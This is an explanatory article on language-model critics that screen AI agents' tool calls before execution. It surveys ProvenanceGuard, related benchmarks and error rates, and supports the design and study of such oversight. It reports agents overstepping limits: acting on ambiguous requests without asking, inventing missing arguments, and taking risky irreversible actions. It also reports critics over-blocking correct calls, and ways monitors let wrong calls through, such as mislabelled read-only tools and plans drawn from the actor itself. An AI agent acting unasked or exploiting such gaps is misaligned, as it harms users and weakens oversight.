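# Language-model critics that check tool calls against the user's intent before execution

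## What a tool call is, and what a critic adds before it runs

A tool call is a structured request by a language model to run a named function with particular argument values. A model on its own produces only text, so it needs tool calls to send emails, edit files, book flights or move money. Developers call the combination of model, tools and surrounding program an agent. A call can be syntactically valid and still do something the user never wanted. One remedy is to have a language model judge whether each proposed call fits the user's request before the call runs. Researchers call this model a reviewer, judge, verifier, guard or critic. The model that works on the task and proposes the calls is the actor. The critic may be a separate model or the actor's own model run again with a different prompt.

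### One turn of the agent loop

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to request $30 from a friend, Daniel. The actor receives this request along with each tool's name, a short description of what it does, and a schema listing its arguments and their types. Suppose there are two tools, `money_request` and `money_transfer`, and each takes a recipient and an amount. The actor proposes `money_transfer(recipient="@danielharrison", amount=30)`. The surrounding program parses the proposal and runs the function, which sends Daniel $30 instead of requesting it from him. The program then appends the result, perhaps a line confirming the payment, to the conversation. The actor reads the result and decides whether to make another call, ask the user a question or give a final answer, which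 completes one turn of the loop.

An ordinary program can check much of this before the call runs. A schema check confirms that the call names an existing tool and supplies arguments of the required names and types. Here `money_transfer` exists, the recipient is a string, the amount is a number and neither is missing, so the call passes. It would also pass a much stricter check that required the recipient to be a real account among the user's contacts and the amount to be below the user's balance. The call is wrong because it doesn't match the user's request, which isn't part of any schema.

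This is a wrong-tool error: a valid call to a tool that does not do what the user asked. The term also covers a call made when none of the available tools fits, where the actor ought to have declined or asked. If the actor had picked `money_request` and filled in 300, the fault would be an argument mismatch, meaning the right tool with a value that contradicts the request and the history, or that nothing in them supports. (She and colleagues add a third kind, for requests that leave several readings open.)

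Other calls are wrong because of the state, which is the set of facts in the environment that a call depends on or changes. The request and the arguments don't reveal these errors. For example, *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, includes a shop policy that allows the agent to exchange an order only if its status is "delivered". An exchange call with the right order number and replacement item is still wrong if the parcel has not arrived.

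### The critic as a function

She and colleagues write the critic down as a function, which is a convenient way to see what it has to work with:

guard(*t*, *a*, *q*, *D*, *h*) ∈ {Aligned, Misaligned}

Here *t* is the proposed tool, *a* the values assigned to its arguments, *q* the user's request, *D* the set of tool descriptions and *h* the history of earlier calls with their outputs. In the $30 case, a critic can detect the mismatch even if *h* is empty, because the description of `money_transfer` in *D* states that the tool pays money out, while *q* is a request to receive it. In the exchange case, if the actor never looked up the order, its status is not in *h*, and a critic with only these five inputs can at most flag that the status has not been checked.

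A critic can return more than a yes-or-no verdict. *Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) describes a reviewer, built at Apple, that returns its reasoning, a short message and a true-or-false error flag. If the flag is true, the program passes the feedback to the actor, which revises the call. Other systems block the call, ask the user to confirm it, or have the critic choose among several candidate calls. Designs also differ in which calls the critic checks, how much of the conversation it receives, and what it compares the call with (the request, the tool's description, the current state). Some use a prompted general-purpose model as the critic, and others use a model trained for the job.

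A critic makes a false acceptance if it lets the $30 transfer through, and a false rejection if it stops or alters a correct `money_request` call. Neither error rate is very informative alone, since a critic that approves everything has no false rejections and one that blocks everything has no false acceptances. Ta and colleagues therefore report both the share of the actor's errors that review corrects and the share of its correct responses that review makes incorrect.

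### Why the check comes before execution

Some actions can't be undone, so the critic checks calls before they run, even though it would have more to go on afterwards, when it could see the result. Nobody can recall an email, and Daniel may not send the money back. Even when an action is reversible in principle, reversing it takes information that the action may have destroyed, which Ta and colleagues call the state recovery problem. In their example, an agent deletes an alarm when it should have updated it, and can restore the alarm only if the old settings are still somewhere in its context. Over a long task with many possible branches, keeping everything that might need restoring takes up a great deal of context.

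The actor also can't rely on errors from the environment to detect its mistakes. Tools do return errors, and actors often recover from them. In *ToolSandbox*, a simulated phone that Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024) built to test agents, trying to send a message while cellular service is off produces a connection error. The actor can then turn the service on and try again, and the failed attempt does no harm. But the mistaken payment to Daniel succeeds without an error, and its confirmation looks like one for a correct payment.

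Developers can build some rules into the tools themselves, though usually not all of them. In the airline and retail systems of Yao and colleagues, the tools return an error if a payment method isn't in the customer's profile. But the airline's booking tool doesn't check the baggage allowance, which varies with membership and cabin class. It accepts whatever number the agent enters for the bags the customer must pay for.

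A critic that reviews a tool call before it runs has no result to read. Ta and colleagues' first reviewer, GPT-4o with a minimal prompt, marked valid calls as incomplete because they contained no answer for the user, although the answer could come only after the call had run. This caused redundant rounds of review in 23% of cases. An explicit instruction that a tool call is a complete step by itself reduced this to 8%. Even with this instruction, the critic has to predict what a call will do from the tool's description and whatever the history records about the state. A vague description or an out-of-date record weakens the prediction, however capable the critic is.

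### The benchmarks

Much of the evidence on critics comes from tests designed for actors. The simplest is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, or BFCL, by Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), which pairs requests with function descriptions and compares the parsed structure of the model's call with that of a correct one. Its "simple" cases offer one function and test the arguments, while its "multiple" cases offer several and also test the choice of function. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) draws the same distinction. The irrelevance cases offer no suitable function, so the right response is to make no call. *LoopTool* (2025) counts 3,951 single-turn and 1,000 multi-turn cases in the third version of BFCL.

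In τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, and the agent has a policy document and tools that read and write a hidden database. An attempt at one of the 165 tasks succeeds if the final database matches the single correct outcome and the agent's replies contain the required information. A second measure, pass^k, gives the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. Yao and colleagues concede that an attempt can still succeed when the agent breaks the policy by filing a return without asking the customer to confirm, a gap in the grading that matters for critics.

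*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom support domain in which the customer also has tools, for instance to toggle the phone's airplane mode. The agent and the customer can therefore both change the state, and the agent learns about the phone only from what the customer reports. The benchmark scores the 114 telecom tasks by testing the final state, such as whether the phone has service.

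ToolSandbox has 1,032 scenarios and 34 tools, many of which depend on settings the user never mentions. For example, sending a message needs cellular service, which the agent cannot switch on while the phone is in low battery mode. Lu and colleagues grade each run against milestones (events that must happen) and minefields (events that must not). In some scenarios they withhold a tool that the task needs, and an agent scores zero if it invents the missing value and continues.

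To test a critic on any of these, a researcher runs the same tasks with and without it and compares the actor's scores. The difference is the critic's net effect, which is the gain from errors it fixed minus the loss from correct calls it spoiled.

### Where the idea comes from

Critics of tool calls grew out of 2023 research on whether models can correct their own text. In *Self-Refine*, by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), one model writes a draft, gives feedback on it and revises it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose by an average of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks. Most of that gain came from tasks such as dialogue and sentence-writing under constraints, while GPT-4's score on mathematics rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed the poor result in mathematics to a failure to detect errors. ChatGPT's feedback on the maths answers was "everything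 looks good" in 94% of instances. When an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong, the gain exceeded 5%.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to agents that act. An actor attempts the whole task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third model writes a note on what went wrong, which the actor reads before its next try. An agent using this method completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator. However, the program resets the simulated environment between tries. A payment system offers no such reset, so a critic of payments has to do its work before the first attempt.

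*CRITIC*, by Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), added outside evidence to the reviewing step. The model checks its answer with a search engine or a code interpreter and uses the results to revise it. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, ChatGPT's score (F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer) rose from 42.8 to 52.9. When the model had to generate its own evidence instead of searching, the score rose only to 46.1. The older model text-davinci-003 did not improve on the same questions without search.

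Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that some of the reported gains in reasoning depended on oracle labels. The experimenters' program used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising, so a right answer could never turn into a wrong one. When they removed the labels, the gains vanished. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of self-correction and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. They concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They count feedback from a different model as external, so the finding bears most directly on critics that use the actor model itself for a second pass.

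The models in that experiment are long out of date, but later work has narrowed the finding without overturning it. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension, arithmetic and causal inference. A second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task, and in others it brought large gains. Part of the spread is plain arithmetic. If Acc₀ is the accuracy of the first answers, then

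change in accuracy = (1 − Acc₀) × recovery rate − Acc₀ × harm rate,

where the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and the harm rate the share of right answers that it ruins. Llama-3.1-8B started at 17.4% on the arithmetic problems, with a recovery rate of 35.0% and a harm rate of 19.1%, and gained 25.5 points. A model that started at 90% with those same two rates would lose almost 14. The better the actor, the less room its reviewer has for false alarms.

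Whether self-correction helps also depends on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, a problem whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. On harder general reasoning and knowledge questions, that figure was as high as 13.25%. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same chance to revise their answers without new information. People improved, but the models' second answers to multiple-choice maths questions were mostly no better than a fresh attempt, and their ratings of film reviews got worse. Newer models in the GPT-5 series followed the same pattern. Tao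 and colleagues conclude that revision without outside information cannot reduce a model's uncertainty about the answer. That seems too strong as a general claim, because self-correction did help on the logic problems, where the formula contains everything needed to test an answer.

A critic can check some tool calls using only the text it already has, but others depend on facts that text may not contain. It can tell that `money_transfer` does not request money by reading the user's sentence and the tool's description. But it can't tell whether a parcel has arrived by rereading the conversation, unless an earlier call has looked that up.

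## Checking the choice of tool and the reading of the request

The simplest way to check a tool call with a language model is to give the model the conversation and the call and ask whether they match. InferAct, the critic in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (2024), works roughly this way. It runs only when the actor attempts an action that developers have marked in advance as critical. A language model then infers from the chain of actions what the actor is trying to do, compares this with what the user wants, and alerts a person if the two differ. One objection, raised by She and colleagues, is that InferAct's prompt has the model judge whether the agent is progressing correctly towards the user's task but never defines progress. Without explicit criteria, two models can apply different standards to the same call, and a developer who reads the verdict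 later can't tell which standard was applied.

The critic ProvenanceGuard breaks the judgement into narrower questions. Its name comes from provenance analysis, which database researchers use to trace where a piece of data came from and which records justify it. For a tool call, the choice of tool and the argument values should trace back to the user's request, the tool descriptions or the results of earlier calls. The source must justify the call, not just cause it. As Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it.

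### Requests that leave the choice open

Besides wrong-tool errors and argument mismatches, She and colleagues define a third fault, the interpretation error, in which the request and the history allow several readings and the actor picks one without asking. In their example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request without explaining how. The agent could pay it, reject it or ask what the user wants, and it pays. The payment tool works as described and the amount is correct, so the only fault is that the user never chose to pay.

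She and her colleagues call such a request underspecified. They distinguish this from ordinary ambiguity, which depends only on the wording, because underspecification also depends on the context. "Pay Daniel back" is underspecified at the start of a conversation, but not after an earlier call has shown that the user's only open debt to Daniel is $30. A critic therefore can't tell from the request alone whether it is underspecified.

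### Three conditions for an aligned call

She and colleagues turn the three faults into three logical conditions. The symbols are those of their guard function (tool *t*, arguments *a*, request *q*, tool descriptions *D*, history *h*), plus the subtask *s*, a unit of work small enough for one tool call. The condition on the tool is

ToolProven(*t*, *q*, *D*) ≜ ∃ *d* ∈ *D*, *s* ∈ *S*: SpecifiedBy(*t*, *d*) ∧ ContributeTo(*s*, *q*) ∧ RelevantTo(*d*, *s*)

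The condition requires that the tool has a description and that the function described is relevant to some subtask that would advance the user's request. `money_transfer` has a description and is relevant to sending Daniel money, but the condition fails because sending him money does nothing for a user who wants to receive $30.

The condition on the arguments takes over the description *d*ₜ and subtask *s*ₜ that satisfied the first one:

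ParamProven(*a*, *d*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *q*, *h*) ≜ CanAddress(*d*ₜ, *a*, *s*ₜ) ∧ ∀(*p*, *v*) ∈ *a* ∃ *e* ∈ *E*(*q*, *h*): DerivedFrom(*p*, *v*, *e*)

The call with these arguments must be able to carry out the subtask, and the value *v* of every parameter *p* must follow from a piece of evidence *e* in *E*(*q*, *h*), the set of facts stated in the request or returned by earlier calls. The value need not appear there word for word. For example, if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, the evidence supports a payment of $1,700. Arguments that are meant to be newly written, such as the body of an email, are exempt from the evidence requirement, so ProvenanceGuard does not check whether an email's text is right.

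The third condition requires that the context leave only one option:

InterpProven(*t*, *a*, *q*, *D*, *h*, *s*ₜ) ≜ ¬∃ (*t*′, *a*′): (*t*′, *a*′) ≢ (*t*, *a*) ∧ Admissible(*t*′, *a*′, *q*, *D*, *h*, *s*ₜ)

A call is admissible if it meets the first two conditions for the current subtask. InterpProven holds when no genuinely different call is also admissible.

This is a demanding standard. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), which deals with agents that operate a computer's screen, uses a looser one. It counts an action as aligned if the action serves the user's instruction, has no unauthorized or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be read as contributing to the task, even if it is inefficient or fails. Suppose a user asks for a table for two at any Italian restaurant nearby, and five places are suitable. The looser definition allows the agent to book any of them. InterpProven, taken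 literally, requires the critic to stop whichever booking the actor proposes, because each one rules out the other four.

### How the pipeline applies them

ProvenanceGuard applies the conditions in order and stops at the first failure, so a call with the wrong tool never reaches the later checks. Before any model runs, an ordinary program confirms that the tool exists and looks up whether it changes state. Read-only calls pass without further review.

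The filter depends on labels from the tools' developers. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting applications to tools, has a comparable label for destructive tools. According to *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), under the specification an unlabelled tool counts as destructive, and client programs should distrust labels unless they come from a trusted server. A tool wrongly labelled harmless would escape all three of ProvenanceGuard's stages. If the actor looks up the wrong Daniel, the lookup goes unchecked because reads are exempt, and the account number it returns then counts as evidence for the payment that follows.

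In stage one, a language model judges whether the tool's description is relevant to the current subtask. In stage two, the model first decides which arguments ought to have a source, then looks for evidence for each and checks that the call can carry out the subtask. (Ma, Wang and colleagues, by contrast, have a separate model write down the expected value before the judge sees the proposed one.) In stage three, the model considers whether more than one action would be acceptable in the context. The prompt for this stage leaves out the actor's proposal because, according to She and colleagues, a model that sees the proposed action may rationalize it or look for an alternative in order to contradict it.

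The $30 request shows what each stage can catch. Suppose the actor's plan for the step is "request $30 from Daniel" but it proposes `money_transfer`. Stage one rejects the call because a tool that pays money out is irrelevant to that subtask. If the actor proposes `money_request` with an amount of 300, stage one passes the call, but stage two finds no evidence for 300. If the amount is 30, stage two also passes the call, stage three finds only one sensible reading of the user's sentence, and the call runs. If the user had written "sort things out with Daniel", stage three would have found that both a payment and a request for payment were possible, and it would have stopped either call.

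ToolProven's first condition requires the subtask to contribute to the request, but the program that implements it takes the subtask from the actor's own plan and checks only that the tool suits it. Suppose the actor has misread the user and its plan is "send Daniel $30". `money_transfer` suits that plan, and the recipient and the amount are both in the user's sentence. Stage three would find a single reading of the request, but its prompt omits the proposed call, so the model could not see that the call contradicts that reading, and the wrong payment would go through. She and colleagues acknowledge that the plan can justify a call that is wrong for the user. They kept the actor's plan because a critic that drew up its own would be slower and might contradict the actor's when the actor was right.

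### One judge prompt against three stages

She and her colleagues tested the pipeline on traces, which are records of an agent's calls and their results. The first set came from WorkBench, a benchmark of 690 simulated workplace tasks, each with specified correct actions. They took GPT-4's runs on tasks with state-changing tools and classed a trace as wrong if any state-changing call departed from the correct sequence. This gave 62 wrong traces and 326 successful ones.

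For underspecified requests, the researchers used the part of Agent-SafetyBench that tests whether agents call tools before they have the necessary information. GPT-5 produced one trace for each of 188 cases, and two of the researchers labelled the traces by hand, disagreeing on eight. They resolved the disagreements and discarded six unsuitable cases, leaving 148 traces with a misaligned call and 34 without.

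Two single prompts served as baselines for the pipeline. The plain judge prompt gives the model the definitions of the three faults and asks for a verdict. The provenance prompt also tells it to look for evidence for the tool, the arguments and the reading of the request, all in one pass. Each method ran on 11 models, five times per trace. The averages were as follows.

| | Plain judge prompt | Provenance prompt | Staged pipeline |
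|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 148 misaligned Agent-SafetyBench traces | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Missed, of 62 wrong WorkBench traces | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Stopped, of 34 aligned Agent-SafetyBench traces | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Stopped, of 326 successful WorkBench traces | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

On the underspecified requests, about 30 of the 42 points of improvement came from telling the model what evidence to look for. The rest came from the separate stages, which helped weak models most. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 56.4% of the misaligned traces with the provenance prompt and 4.6% in the pipeline. Gemini 3 Flash missed 0.8% with the prompt and 1.1% in the pipeline, so the stages did not help it catch more of them.

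The low miss rate is weak evidence without the results on the 34 aligned traces, because a critic that blocked everything would miss nothing. Such a critic would be right 81% of the time on the Agent-SafetyBench set, since 81% of the traces are misaligned. By the averages in the table, the plain judge prompt is right only 62% of the time and the pipeline about 96%, so indiscriminate blocking can't explain the pipeline's result.

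The pipeline's effect on false rejections is harder to determine. The difference between 10.9% and 14.5% of 34 traces is about one trace. The rate rose for eight of the 11 models, by 8 points on average among those eight, and for Gemini 3 Flash it rose from 4.1% to 17.6%. None of the increases was statistically significant, but She and colleagues warn against reading much into that, because so small a sample could easily hide a real difference. Since the rate rose for most of the models, a modest increase seems more likely than none.

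On WorkBench, the pipeline stopped fewer successful traces than either prompt did for all 11 models. For the strongest models, this was partly because it let more traces through in general, including wrong ones. With the plain prompt, GPT-5 missed 2.3% of the wrong traces and stopped 45.2% of the successful ones. In the pipeline, it missed 7.4% and stopped 13.2%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of wrong traces missed rose from 13.1% to 19.5%, while the share of successful traces stopped fell from about 40% to 5%.

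That would be a good tradeoff for most users, because most of what an agent does is fine. WorkBench has about five successful traces for each wrong one. At that ratio and the average rates, 29% of the plain judge's interventions would be on wrong traces, compared with 54% of the pipeline's. The real share of justified interventions may be higher for both, because a "successful" trace can contain a lucky guess at an underspecified request.

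The tool check is hard to assess because the experiment did not use the actor's own plans. Neither benchmark records a plan, so She and colleagues had GPT-5 reconstruct each subtask from the request, the history, the tool description and the call being judged. A subtask inferred from a call will tend to fit that call. If GPT-5 wrote "send Daniel $30" for a mistaken transfer, stage one could not have caught the mistake. This leniency would matter most on WorkBench, which has a broader mix of errors than the Agent-SafetyBench subset and is where the pipeline missed the most. It could also help explain why GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught more errors there with the plain prompt, which compares the call directly with the request. But GPT-5 also saw the request, so it may sometimes have written the plan the user wanted, making stage one stricter than it would be in use. A test using plans that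 the actor recorded before proposing each call would show how well the check works.

The traces were also short, averaging just over two steps, and most of the misaligned ones had started to go wrong by the second. A critic has many more chances to block a call needlessly in a task with twenty state-changing calls, and the evidence for a value in a call may appear many steps earlier.

The pipeline makes an average of 3.6 model calls per case and uses about three times the input tokens and nearly five times the output tokens of the plain prompt. It cost $0.011 per case on average, compared with $0.003 for the plain prompt. A case took 2.9 seconds with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 7.5 seconds with Qwen 3.5 9B on a single local graphics card. Developers can offset the extra cost by using a smaller model. GPT-5 mini in the pipeline was cheaper than GPT-5 with the plain prompt, and it missed 1.2%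 of the misaligned Agent-SafetyBench traces, compared with 27.3% for GPT-5. On WorkBench, the two missed about equally few, but GPT-5 mini stopped 14.2% of the successful traces, while GPT-5 stopped 45.2%. GPT-5 mini did worse only on the 34 aligned traces, stopping 11.2% compared with 1.2% for GPT-5.

### When the right verdict is a question

An actor that has chosen the wrong tool can usually correct the call using information it already has. If the request is underspecified, only the user has the missing information. If no available tool can serve the request, an answer from the user won't help. ProvenanceGuard returns the same verdict, "misaligned", for all these faults, but the program can identify which stage rejected the call, so a developer could send failures of the first two stages back to the actor and refer failures of the third to the user.

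Actors can't be relied on to ask for clarification on their own. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, 45 of which don't make clear which item the user means. In one of them, the user wants Alice's "Q3 Plan" email forwarded, but the thread holds two messages from Alice with that subject. The system prompt included an instruction to ask a short question if the request was ambiguous, but the 11 models tested still changed something before asking in 38.8% of runs on the 45 unclear tasks, ranging from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. The models mostly asked when the possible targets were separate items, guessing in 10.6% of runs. They guessed in 76.1% of runs when the target belonged to an email thread, a recurring series or a group of linked tickets, though that figure is based on only eight tasks.

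Higher stakes don't seem to make agents more careful. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 tasks in running and deploying software, with instructions that left out varying amounts of detail. The agents guessed when the target was unclear, were hardly more cautious when a mistake would affect more systems, and overstepped most often on live operations that are hard to undo. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier work in which agents tended to invent missing arguments instead of asking for them. ProvenanceGuard's second stage could catch an invented argument because it has no source.

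A separate check might help because a model that doesn't ask about an ambiguity may still have noticed it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), which used 575 ambiguous questions and 425 unambiguous ones, reports that models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions. An actor in the middle of a task has to raise the issue unprompted, while a critic such as ProvenanceGuard's third stage explicitly prompts the model to check for it, which may be why even weak models did so well on the underspecified traces.

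Even when a request has several readings, a question may not be worth the user's time. The restaurant booking had five admissible answers, and the user may have been happy with any of them. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the agent to score its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in the action. An uncertainty score of 0.5 means that the request leaves open a choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference. In code generation, *CONTRA* (2026) looks for questions whose answers would change how the program behaves, and it tests this partly by running code. Applied to tool calls, the two approaches suggest asking when the readings lead to different calls and the user is likely to care which one runs. This rule is less strict than InterpProven, but it relies on a guess about the user's preferences.

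People don't fully agree on these cases either. In an audit of SABench, annotators agreed that a question was needed in 10 of 13 tasks that the benchmark classes as ambiguous. For *OverAct* (2026), annotators put themselves in the user's place and judged calls that did more than the request needed. They found 71.2% unwanted and 11.8% wanted. The unwanted share was lowest for vague requests, so users who give vague instructions seem readier to accept some initiative. These are also the requests on which a test for a single admissible call is most likely to flag a call.

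In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a critic to choose between executing a call, refusing it and asking a question. They measured its over-ask rate, the share of calls fit to run on which it asks a question, and its under-ask rate, the share of calls needing a question that it lets run. Most of the 18 general-purpose models they tested without special training kept one rate low at the expense of the other. DeepSeek-V3 had an over-ask rate of 3.7% and an under-ask rate of 57.8%. GPT-5.5 had rates of 8.3% and 27.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 was more even at 13.5% and 14.8%. The trained critic, with only 4 billion parameters, had about 5% on both.

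Some of that advantage comes from familiarity with the labels. Chen and colleagues' critic was trained on 7,767 labelled steps, while the other models had only a prompt explaining when to execute and when to ask. On an email service that was absent from the training data, the critic's over-ask rate rose to 16.5% and its under-ask rate to 7.7%. Claude Opus 4.7's rates were 11.5% and 20.5%. The critic's lead in overall accuracy shrank from 18 points to less than 5.

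The boundary can also be moved without retraining. If *p*_E and *p*_A are the probabilities that the model gives to executing and asking, and refusal isn't the most likely verdict, the call runs when

*p*_E / (*p*_E + *p*_A) ≥ τ

and otherwise the critic asks. Raising the threshold τ produces more questions and fewer unapproved actions. The value that minimized the sum of the two error rates was 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

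The right verdict also depends on the user. One user might want to confirm every irreversible step, while another might have approved the routine ones in advance. A critic that receives only the current request can't distinguish between these users. Chen and colleagues built pairs of cases in which the task and the call stayed the same, but a note about the user reversed the correct verdict. Adding the note cut Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy from 72.5% to 56.5%. The accuracy of the trained critic, whose training data included such notes, fell from 88.4% to 87.0%.

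Asking the user more questions can lower task performance. On a subset of SABench, a policy of confirming actions with the user cut unauthorized changes by 52–71% for three models, but it also lowered the share of goals they met by 13 to 17 points. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that performance on programming tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew. Its trained question-writer matched GPT-5's results with 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1, by favouring questions that mattered to the task and that users could answer. The benefit of asking also depends on what is unclear or missing in the request. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification raises success by 15.3 percentage points when the goal is unclear and by 8.1 when the context is unclear. When the request leaves out a constraint, clarification barely changes completion but raises compliance by 4.5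 points.

The timing of questions matters as much as their number. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a separate model asks the user for the missing detail after a tool call has failed. This works when the system rejects a booking, but the wrong "Q3 Plan" email goes out without an error, so the question has to come before that call.

A language model may not be necessary for that kind of case. In the system of *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), ordinary code searches for the client whose record the agent wants to update. If several clients match, the code returns an error listing them with their distinguishing details, and the agent can show the user the list. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) recommends asking a similarly specific question, such as whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex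 Kumar from customer success. A database lookup can detect two clients with the same name every time, but a critic that reads the request is still needed to detect that "handle it" might mean paying or declining.

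## Checking argument values against what the user said

A critic can also check a call one argument at a time. It takes part of the conversation, the function's description, the parameter's name and the proposed value, and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the value is to be correct. The program accepts the value if the score is above a threshold. Ma and colleagues found that critics of this kind reject many correct values, mainly ones that do not appear word for word in the part of the conversation they are given.

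Language models that grade other models' work are more often too lenient than too strict. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 models rated answers to open-ended prompts, and the ratings bunched near the top of the scale because most answers look strong in isolation. But a critic can't judge a vehicle ID such as 657356933 in isolation. It has to compare the ID with other text, which may be missing.

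### Why part of the conversation is missing

Agents produce long histories, which developers often shorten before passing them to a model. Ma and colleagues cite a trimmer in OpenAI's software kit for agents, which cuts tool outputs longer than 500 characters unless they are from the last two turns. Shorter inputs cost less and can be easier for a model to use. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, models recall details less accurately as the input grows. But OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025) lists the sudden loss of earlier IDs and constraints among the known drawbacks of dropping old turns.

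A critic may need old tool results to check a value that the actor copied from them. Anthropic describes clearing such results as one of the safest ways to save context space, reasoning that an agent rarely needs to reread raw output from much earlier in a task, but this reasoning applies less to a critic.

Ma and colleagues similarly limited their critics' input to the last three steps or the last five calls, depending on the benchmark, and to the first 1,000 characters of each tool's result.

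### Five derivation paths

A tool call can get a correct argument value in several ways, which Ma and colleagues call derivation paths. An ordinary program assigns each value to a path by matching text, trying the rules in the order below and stopping at the first that fits.

| Path | Where the program finds the value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | In the conversation as the critic sees it | The user wants a car at Perth Airport, and the actor searches for `Perth Airport` |
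| History-only | In the full history, but not in the part the critic sees | A vehicle ID far down a long list of search results |
| Format | In the full history, after converting the case, spacing, date, number or true-or-false value | The user writes "3 March 2026", and the call contains `2026-03-03` |
| Default | In the tool's schema, as the value to use when the user doesn't mention the argument | The user asks for a picture without mentioning quality, and the call contains `high` |
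| No-source | Nowhere, by any of these rules | The user owes two months' rent at $850, and the call pays `1700` |

The path records only how easily someone could find a value in the text. A no-source value may not be invented, as the rent payment shows. In another case, a user asks for an alarm at "5 in the afternoon" and the correct value is `17:00`, which the rules also miss because they convert dates but not times of day. A visible value can still be wrong, because an actor can copy the wrong thing.

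Values outside the visible path are common. In the multi-step travel tasks that Ma and colleagues used, 17% of the correct values were history-only and 28% were no-source. For 94% of the history-only values, the relevant tool result was still in the critic's input, but the 1,000-character limit on each result had cut it off before the value. Raising that limit would therefore have helped more than keeping more old calls.

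### The derivation gap

Critics differ widely in the scores they give. On the travel tasks, one critic accepts 80% of correct values with a threshold of 0.002, and another does so with a threshold of 0.631. Ma and colleagues therefore set the threshold τ separately for each critic, benchmark and type of input, at the point where the critic accepts 80% of all correct values. If *A*τ(*p*) is the share of correct values on path *p* that the critic accepts at that threshold, the derivation gap of the path is

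Gapτ(*p*) = *A*τ(visible) − *A*τ(*p*)

A critic that accepts 86.6% of correct visible values but only 50.5% of correct defaults will produce more false rejections when the actor relies on a default. Measuring how well the critic ranks correct values above wrong ones within a path could miss this problem. If the critic lowered its score for every default by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but a program with a single threshold would reject more correct defaults.

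The measurements cover three benchmarks. FC-RewardBench has 630 single requests, each with a correct call and a wrong one that a model made. These requests have no earlier calls, so nothing is cut. *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 travel tasks that use functions from Booking.com. The actor has to infer values from the user's constraints or find them in long search results. Annotators deleted results that would have made a second answer acceptable, so each task has one valid path. *FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 800 financial queries, with correct sequences of calls that models produced and finance experts reviewed. It has no labelled wrong arguments, so Ma and colleagues made some by rule, for instance by swapping a company's ticker symbol or moving a date by one to three years.

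Two of the seven critics, CLM and Jev, are scoring models that return a probability instead of text. The other five are ordinary language models, and their score is the probability that their answer's first word is "Yes". The table gives their gaps in percentage points. "Not visible" combines the other four paths.

| Critic | FC-RewardBench: not visible | FC-RewardBench: default | ComplexFuncBench: not visible | ComplexFuncBench: history-only | FinTrace: not visible | FinTrace: no-source |
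|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLM | 8.2 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 66.6 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| Jev | 8.1 | 20.3 | 22.7 | 59.4 | 27.8 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.4 | 21.3 | 34.7 | 76.8 | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6 | 14.4 | 33.3 | 74.9 | 24.0 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.3 | 36.0 | 26.0 | 57.1 | 29.8 | 31.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3 | 49.0 | 24.0 | 56.0 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.3 | 50.5 | 36.1 | 80.5 | 30.7 | 32.5 |

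A larger model doesn't remove the gap. Qwen3.8-27B has a smaller history-only gap than the two smaller Qwen models but a larger gap on defaults and no-source values. Ma and colleagues tested no frontier model, so it is unclear how much of this applies to the strongest models now available as critics.

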